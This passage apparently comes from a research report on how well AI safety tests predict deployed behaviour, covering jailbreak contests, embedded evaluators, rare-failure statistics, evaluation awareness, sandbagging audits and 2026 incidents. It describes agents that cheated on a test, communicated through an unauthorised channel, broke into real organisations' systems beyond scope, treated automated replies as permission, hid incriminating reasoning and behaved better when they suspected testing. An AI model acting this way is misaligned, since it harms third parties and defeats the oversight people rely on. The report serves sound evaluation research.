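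The Gray Swan paper reports similar weaknesses in older and newer versions of a model, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the contest. More capable models were not consistently more robust, and o3-mini and o4-mini had very different failure rates despite comparable abilities. A developer therefore can't assume that general improvements in the next model will solve the problem.

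This evidence is about weaknesses that persist. It doesn't directly show whether fixes wear off, because developers had not necessarily tried to fix these attacks between versions. To measure durability directly, someone would have to record which attacks a developer had fixed and rerun them, along with new variants, on each later model. The paper also covers only models from 2025 or earlier.

The contest could become a way to check whether fixes last. Gray Swan planned to keep the 4,700 attacks private, so that developers can't train on them, and to update them through later contests. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, a successor contest ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026, with AISI, the US centre and several large developers as partners. A new total of successful attacks from each round won't show whether fixes last, because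 the participants, scenarios and prizes may have changed. Rerunning old attacks on new models would be more informative.

### Reporting a flaw in a model

Someone who finds a flaw in a model often has nowhere suitable to report it. The flaw may not be a security problem in the usual sense, and the same attack may work on models from several companies. The person's testing can also look just like misuse, so the developer may suspend their account.

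In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and co-authors made three proposals, mostly borrowed from software security:

- Researchers should use a standard form for reporting AI flaws and follow agreed rules of conduct, which would make reports easier to reproduce and sort.
- Developers should run disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws, with a "safe harbour", a promise of legal protection for researchers who follow the rules.
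- The industry should build a way to pass reports on to everyone whom a flaw may affect.

The Gray Swan results support the last proposal in particular, because an attack reported to one developer may work on another's model. They also show the danger of publishing too early, since one developer's fix doesn't protect other developers' customers. A standard form would also help with counting if it recorded which reports describe the same attack.

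Several developers already pay for reports of safety flaws. OpenAI launched a bounty alongside GPT-5.5 for universal jailbreaks that defeat the model's biology safeguards. Reflection is co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty, run by Gray Swan, for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. Totals from such programmes can hardly be compared. A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks might receive one valid report or none, while a contest that rewards every success can produce tens of thousands for the same model.

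Most readers learn about outside tests from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing and safeguards. In survey answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK institutes and three independent laboratories among the testers of its o3 model. These testers had access to early versions and the final launch candidate. OpenAI said it reports their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant".

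That wording lets OpenAI judge what is relevant, and it covers findings but not what changed because of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a broad set of outside assessments for GPT-5, on topics from deception to offensive cybersecurity, but the range of topics shows only what was tested. Without publishing the attack, a system card could state for each serious finding what the developer changed, who retested it, whether the retest included variants, and whether the public received the version that was tested.

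### Evaluators inside the companies

Testers who see a model only around its release can't easily follow what happens to a fix afterwards. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies then signed a White House accord with a looser pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

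An investigation that summer had shown how little investigators can analyse themselves in a short visit. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from another research group examined the incident. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that they had six days on site in total. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

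Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public.

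Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, where SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, starts, need its approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Accenture. It will pay Accenture directly, and the two already have a joint business group, as Tom's Guide points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Unlike Accenture, METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

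METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first large report on Anthropic after the announcement, examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this work had begun earlier and was separate from the embedded programme. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help others go faster. The report is therefore a poor test of the new terms, though similar disputes could easily arise over fixes, because an exact description of a safeguard also helps attackers.

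OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

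Critics quickly objected that this was less than Altman had promised. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The access does seem to fall short of the promise, since few employees work under such limits, but it still goes well beyond testing a finished model.

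Apollo's terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are the most detailed. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused.

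Apollo will assess four claims rather than count findings. Two of them are that strong testing does not lead the models to work against their developers, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. Apollo will receive versions of models from different stages of training, along with records of the changes OpenAI made during training. Those records are probably the closest thing to a list of fixes for a model. With them, Apollo could check whether a change that corrected a behaviour at one stage still worked at a later one, which outsiders can't do with a finished model.

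## Whether passing an AI safety test predicts behaviour in use

A model can pass every retest of its fixes and still misbehave in public use. Some failures are too rare to appear in a test, and others occur only in uses the testers did not try. The released system may also differ from the one they tested, or the model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. OpenAI has compared forecasts made before a release with what its models did afterwards, which gives some evidence of how far the two differ.

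### Failures too rare for the test to find

The 3/n bound for retests of a single attack also applies to a whole test. If a model fails with probability p in each case, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which would mean 30,000 failures in 100 million uses.

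The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be far lower or even zero. But lowering the bound takes a lot of testing. A developer who wants to rule out a rate of more than 100 failures in 100 million uses needs about 3 million trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and that the test cases resemble real ones and occur in the same proportions. Both assumptions often fail. If the testers made their 10,000 cases by rewording 100 basic scenarios, and the model responds to every version of a scenario in much the same way, they have learned little more than they would from 100 trials. The bound would then be nearer 3% than 0.03%.

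*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily.

Williams and colleagues suggest that testers could oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the bias. Suppose a failure can occur only when a user gives the model access to a bank account, which happens in 1% of conversations. If 10,000 trials all come from that 1% and none fails, they put an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate there and 0.0003% on the overall rate. The overall bound is a hundred times lower than a random sample of the same size would give, but it holds only if the testers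 are right that the other 99% of conversations are safe.

### Uses that the test leaves out

Running more trials does not show how often an assistant fails in a kind of use that the test leaves out. In a hypothetical example, 95% of an assistant's uses are ordinary chat and 5% are long tasks in which it uses tools. The developer tests only chat and sees no failures in 10,000 trials. If the assistant fails in 1% of the long tasks, 100 million uses will include 50,000 failures from those tasks alone, more than the 30,000 that the 3/n bound seemed to allow. Ten times as many chat trials without a failure would lower the bound to 3,000 but would not change the actual number of failures.

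Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether public chats can be used to forecast how often models misbehave in real use. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024, and had five recent OpenAI models write new final answers to them. An automated grader counted 19 kinds of misbehaviour in these answers, and the researchers compared the resulting rates with those in real ChatGPT use. For three of the models, GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the forecasts were off by a factor of roughly three on average, which is fairly good for chats that are two or three years old.

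For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tools and long tasks, such as lying about tool use or misrepresenting how much work the model has completed, forecast errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Since 95% of all the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, a few very large errors probably account for much of the 37-fold difference. But we would expect some difference, because the user wrote no more than two messages in about two-thirds of the WildChat sample, and short chats can't contain a failure that develops over hours of work.

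### Tests of a different configuration

Testers often examine a model without the safeguards that surround it after release. One example is a simulation whose results AISI published on 28 September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI tested the model before its public release, with its cyber classifiers switched off. OpenAI designed these filters to block dangerous cyber activity. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Nobody had asked for these attacks, which went beyond the scope of the security test the models were carrying out.

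The public version has the filters, so the 29.2% does not predict how often it will do this. The simulation also had no person supervising the work. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor might have refused. But the model still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local systems, so the vague reply can't fully explain the attacks.

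OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. Both results could be right, since the tasks and conditions were different, but a reader who saw only one would draw the wrong conclusion about the other setting. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

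The configuration a model runs in can greatly change its test results. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer infrastructure while working on the same kind of task as in the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and the software that normally surrounds it. The word "can" suggests that this was among the larger reductions. After the incident, OpenAI also had a good reason to show that its products were safer than its experiments.

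Testing a model with its safeguards off is useful because it shows what the model would do if someone got past the filters, and because developers often run models internally without the full set. However, the result doesn't describe how the product behaves with its safeguards on. A test with every safeguard in place provides little information about internal use without them.

It isn't always clear whether a test is easier or harder than real conditions. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that helped the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and no security team was watching the network. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models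 a better starting position than AISI intended. But the network was small and new, while real companies often have old, forgotten systems that are easier to attack. AISI also noted that a human guiding the model, or a bigger budget, could have improved the results.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, could make a model look safer than it is. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 2% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 80% of test cases and 5% of real ones, the two rates are:

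- in the test: 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 2% = 0.48%
- in use: 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2% = 1.9%

The test would then understate the problem by a factor of four, even if its cases were otherwise perfectly realistic.

To measure how easily GPT-5.2 can recognise tests, Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of the model full transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but did the same for only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations mistaken for tests involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

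A model that can recognise a test when asked may not have noticed that it was being tested while doing the task. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's written reasoning. Their alignment tests included a set that Apollo Research and OpenAI had introduced in 2025. In 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from these tests, depending on the group of tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of samples from the alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

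These figures show that the model often notices it is being tested, but they don't show whether noticing changes what it does. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this by inserting or removing passages about being tested in the model's reasoning. They then measured how often the model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) recounts that the rate changed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the task stays the same and only the belief about the test differs. OpenAI has since acknowledged that awareness of being tested has influenced the results of some alignment tests.

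Other studies agree that awareness of being tested can affect a model's behaviour, but they differ on the size and direction of the effect. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test, and found that the effect varied in size and direction from model to model. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models which mention the test often behave more safely. This correlation doesn't show that awareness causes the safer behaviour, because more careful reasoning might lead a model both to mention the test and to behave more safely.

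The broadest of the new studies, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), covers 37 models that anyone can download. Changing how requests were framed had a statistically significant effect on safety behaviour in 21 of 140 comparisons. About seven would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so some of the effects are probably real, but most comparisons showed no clear effect. In the most extreme case, the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by 30 percentage points.

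Nayan and colleagues worry that tests overstate safety, but they also found that outright refusals fell by 5.8 points when the request was framed as hypothetical. If a model treats a test as hypothetical, this effect would make it look less safe in the test than in use. They measured several aspects of awareness and found them mostly unrelated, so a developer can't use a single awareness score to correct its test results.

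Awareness of being tested is even harder to measure when a model doesn't mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints, a kind of optional label, to its Python code only during tests. The researchers found cases where the model added these hints, which showed it was behaving as if in a test, even though its reasoning didn't mention one. The developer Reflection found that its Beam model mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as in real use, except in the jailbreak test. But *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware. The problem may be growing, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

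A model's suspicion that it is being tested also makes the test less reliable, but the effect is smaller if the model is equally suspicious in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. If a model thinks a code review request looks like a test, it will probably think the same when a customer sends that request, so the test remains a fair guide. But if it becomes suspicious because its computer has no other users, the test will be misleading. To separate the two, AISI collected records of its staff's everyday work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for comparison.

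According to AISI, the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results is that the model may have recognised the simulation. It may have attacked less because it suspected that someone was watching, or more because it realised that the victims were not real, so the 29.2% could be too low or too high.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to overcome the 3/n bound. They measured the probability that a model would comply with each request, rather than recording each trial only as a pass or failure. A model that refuses a request once might comply in one attempt out of 10,000, and that probability can be measured even if the model never complies during the test. Requests with relatively high probabilities warn of what a larger number of users will find.

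The researchers ranked the requests in a test by this probability and looked at how the highest values grew with the size of the sample. The pattern was regular enough to extend. Roughly, if p is the probability for the worst request in a sample, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the sample becomes ten times larger. An invented example in which the factor is three-quarters gives:

| Requests | −log₁₀ p | Chance that the worst request succeeds on one attempt |
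|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

A developer who had tested 1,000 requests could fill in the first two rows and forecast the other two. The developer would probably have seen no failures in 1,000 single attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested a method for forecasting risk across a large set of requests from a smaller sample. The requests asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were that close. A forecast that is too low would give a developer false confidence, and the method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

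In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings of the same answer. In a smaller experiment that used whole answers, they predicted whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts, and were right about three-quarters of the time. The method also predicted fairly well whether a model would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but only in multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to what the model would do in a real task.

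The study used large samples to represent real use, but drew them from the same source as the small ones. It therefore provides evidence that developers can forecast rare failures when test cases resemble real ones. It did not test what happens when they differ, for example because attackers change their requests when one approach fails. The forecasts also depend on only the ten highest probabilities in the test, so a different sample could give a noticeably different forecast.

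### Forecasts that OpenAI checked after release

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI directly compared forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour with its behaviour in real use. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next answer. An automated grader then counted the misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the same grader examined real conversations with it. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tools.

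When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecasts correctly predicted in 92% of cases whether it would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 54% of the same cases, little better than chance. This is probably the clearest evidence that a traditional safety test can be a poor guide to behaviour in use. OpenAI selects those prompts because they are difficult, so they are not a representative sample of use.

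Forecasts and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model. But even a crude forecast would correlate strongly with the real rates, because some kinds of misbehaviour are many times more common than others, whichever the model.

The crude forecast is that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues predicted in advance that their method would beat it for GPT-5.4, but the results did not support this. Their method was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It did better in the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was closer in 8 of them. A developer whose new model is much like the last one may therefore gain little from the simulation, although the developer can't know beforehand that the models will behave alike.

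The largest error concerned what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 20 times the forecast. This error, like most of the other large ones, came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments and much less from changes in what users asked. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They have since corrected what they think was the main cause, a difference in the software that generates the answers.

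The method would also have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. However, the researchers checked this after the release, and calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour in the period, so the result is weak evidence of how many other kinds the method would catch.

The same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, which is a more basic weakness. If the grader can't detect some subtle form of deception, it will miss it both before and after release, and the two rates will agree perfectly. The study also leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' software. Outsiders can't repeat it with the same data because the conversations are private. When run on WildChat conversations instead, the method correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9%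 of the time.

Tasks with tools are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model can't be allowed to send real emails or delete real files. Another experiment used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding work, with a second model simulating the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown one real and one simulated transcript mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected by chance, after the researchers gave the second model more information, including a copy of the code the employee had been working on. Realistic transcripts should at least reduce evaluation awareness, but the forecast could still be inaccurate.

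### The incidents of 2026

Several AI agents attacked real organisations in 2026. Most of these attacks happened during tests, so they are not examples of products that passed their tests and then failed in use.

The Hugging Face intrusion occurred during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, which ran with fewer safeguards than its public products. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised channel to communicate. They were trying to cheat on a very difficult test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The setting was also unusual because few customers would leave so many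 agents working for days on problems that may have no solution.

OpenAI had warnings before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, days before the break-in, the security team dealt with an outage that the agents had caused and then let the evaluations resume. The people leading that response did not know how significant the message board was.

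The models' earlier behaviour therefore predicted their later behaviour quite well in this case, and the failure was in what people did with the information. That information came from watching the models at work, though, not from a safety test score. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors after studying this incident, so they should be good at recognising it.

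Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cybersecurity tests. A mistake had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. Axios reports that Meta's models also broke into real systems during pre-release tests.

AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber classifiers were off. The overall rate of 8% of runs depends on how many runs each model had, so it is not an estimate of either model's own rate.

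In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files. Help Net Security lists this among incidents that happened during AI testing, but gives no details of the setting or of any earlier warning. Without those details, the incident can't be used as evidence that a released product failed or that a test missed the problem.

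These incidents are weak evidence about whether a pass predicts safe behaviour in public use, because none of them clearly involved a released product with its normal safeguards. They are better evidence that harm can begin before release. A developer that tests only how its finished product behaves with customers does not test the model during the period when it has the fewest restrictions.

AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable when it assessed GPT-6 Astra. Tests based on such information can show whether a new model repeats a known failure. But a model that passes may still fail in a different way, and AISI acknowledges that finding failures that no earlier model has shown is still an unsolved problem.

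### What a failed test can justify

Even if a pass proves little, a failed test can be a good reason for caution. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 new models have a dangerous tendency. A test detects it in 60% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 800:

| | Fail | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 120 | 80 |
| Other models | 40 | 760 |

A model that fails the test has a 75% chance of being dangerous (120 of 160), up from 20% before the test, so a failure is worth acting on. A model that passes still has about a 10% chance of being dangerous (80 of 840), which many people would consider too high.

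The conclusion depends on a low rate of false alarms. If the test wrongly flagged 40% of safe models, a model that failed would have only a 27% chance of being dangerous, hardly more than before the test. False alarms are a real concern when testers remove safeguards or answer a request for permission with an automated message. A developer can reasonably reply to a failure by showing that it disappears under realistic conditions, if someone else can check the claim.

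The argument is strongest for tests of ability. A model can't break into a network by accident, so a success shows that it has the skill. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. By the reasoning behind the 3/n bound, its true success rate under those conditions is probably above 78%. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would take control of it, and described the results as a minimum. But the UK's cybersecurity agency warned against reading them as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

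A failure is harder to interpret than a success. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to take control of Zero Energy, but it might have succeeded with better tools or more time. A model could also fail on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in tests without being caught when told to do so. These results show no sign that Sol did the same, but a low score alone can't rule it out.

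How much caution a failure justifies also depends on how much disruption the caution would cause. Stopping OpenAI's evaluation on 27 June would have delayed some research by a few days or weeks, and might have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts, and staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

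## Measures that come closer to real impact

The 62,000 successful attacks that Beaumont listed among the UK institute's achievements show that people found many ways to make AI agents misbehave. They don't show what share of the weaknesses remains undiscovered, whether the next one will be harder to find, or whether any developer acted differently as a result. A programme can measure these things if it keeps a few extra records, although each measure can mislead in its own way.

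### The escape rate

An escape rate is the number of flaws found after release divided by the number of all flaws known so far. If testers found 60 flaws in a product before release and other people found 15 more afterwards, the rate is 15 / 75 = 20%. To calculate this, the programme has to record when someone confirmed each flaw, who found it and which versions contain it.

The rate rises as more flaws are found. If another 15 are found in the second year, it becomes 30 / 90 = 33%, even though the original testing is the same. A fair comparison between versions therefore uses the same period after release for each. Software engineers often report the complement, called defect removal efficiency, with a cut-off of 90 days. That cut-off is convenient, but half of the older flaws in Ozment and Schechter's OpenBSD study took at least 2.6 years to be found, so a 90-day rate would have missed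 most of them.

The rate also depends on how hard outsiders look for flaws. A product that nobody attacks or studies will have a low escape rate even if its testing was poor, and the AI search tools of 2026 will raise the rates of versions that shipped before the tools existed. Testers can also lower the rate by reporting trivial flaws before release. With 40 more of these, the same 15 escapes come to 15 / 115, or 13%. Applying the same severity threshold to flaws found before and after release prevents this.

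For AI models, kinds of misbehaviour are easier to count than individual flaws. Williams and colleagues took a similar approach with GPT-5.4, predicting that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT conversations. A new kind above that level would have counted as an escape. The threshold excludes trivial cases, but in a service with 100 million conversations a day, a failure just below it could still happen nearly 3,000 times a day.

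### Planting flaws on purpose

An escape rate is available only after release, when users may already have suffered harm. Planted flaws, also called seeded flaws, give an estimate beforehand. Someone hides 20 flaws in the product without telling the testers where they are. If the testers find 15 of these and 60 real flaws, they have found 75% of the planted ones. If they are equally good at finding real ones, then

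estimated real total = 60 × 20 / 15 = 80

and 20 real flaws remain. This is capture–recapture with the planted flaws in place of a second tester. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the method in the early 1970s, and the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted vulnerabilities to score the competing systems.

With only 20 planted flaws, chance can shift the estimate a lot. Finding 15 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 51% to 91%, which puts the total number of real flaws between 66 and 118. A larger problem is that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, because the people who plant them tend to choose familiar types. If the testers found only half of the real flaws, there are 120 in total and 60 remain, three times as many as estimated. The programme should also record false alarms, and someone has to remove every planted flaw before release.

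### Searching for behaviour hidden in a model

The AI counterpart is an auditing exercise, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In an early exercise in 2025, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden aim, which was to exploit errors in the system that rewarded it during training.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They made 56 models with 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. For the hardest group of models, its average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

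These averages combine very different results for different behaviours. With chat alone, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar exercise with planted biases, in which an auditing agent found racial bias most often and age bias least often. A developer could therefore get a high score by planting the behaviours that its auditors are good at finding. AuditBench's scoring was also generous, since only one of the agent's ten guesses in each run had to be right. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

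Two smaller exercises had opposite results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its true abilities during a test. The team received five models, two of which were sandbagging. It classified only one correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three harmless models. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, still slightly worse than guessing. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exercise at Anthropic with three saboteurs and two harmless models. The auditor classified all five correctly within two hours.

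The difference probably has much to do with concealment. In the sandbagging exercise, an opposing team built the models to fool the auditors and gave the harmless ones odd habits to attract suspicion. Nobody had trained Anthropic's saboteurs to hide. Even so, Anthropic's automated agent caught only one of the three by itself. It had generated clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarising about 2,100 transcripts, and the human auditor found that evidence by reading the most suspicious transcripts. With five models in each exercise, neither result gives a reliable detection rate.

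Failing to find a planted behaviour shows little if the model hardly displays it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) therefore screened AuditBench models first and kept seven that showed their behaviour clearly enough. They also tried their auditing method on behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search by other researchers had found that one of Alibaba's Qwen models sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Kane and colleagues briefly trained a small part of this model on examples of the behaviour, on the theory that a model learns a behaviour faster if it already has it. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% as much of the behaviour as training all of them. The figure was 0% for two kinds of behaviour that the earlier search had not found in the model.

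Natural cases like this avoid the problem that planted ones are artificially easy to find. But auditors can practise only on behaviours that somebody has already discovered, which are probably among the easier ones to find. With this method, the auditor must also guess which behaviour to test for.

### Effort to find the next flaw

If fixes make a product more secure, the next flaw should take longer to find. To measure this, testers record their hours or costs, their skills and tools, and any failed attempts. A team that gives up after 40 hours should record "more than 40 hours". If it leaves the attempt out, the average will cover only the flaws that were easy enough to find.

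The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two AI systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and over 7 hours for the second's. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

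The arithmetic is right, but the comparison uses only one test of each system. AISI does not name the systems or say that they came from the same developer, and it found large differences between developers even among recent models. Some of the gap could therefore reflect a difference between developers rather than six months of progress. The 10 minutes for the first system also exclude the work of inventing the attack, because the expert used one that was already public, while the second system required a new attack. The comparison could also understate progress, because AISI's testers had more experience by the second test, and a team only as skilled as they were at the first test would have needed longer. AISI found much less progress outside biological misuse.

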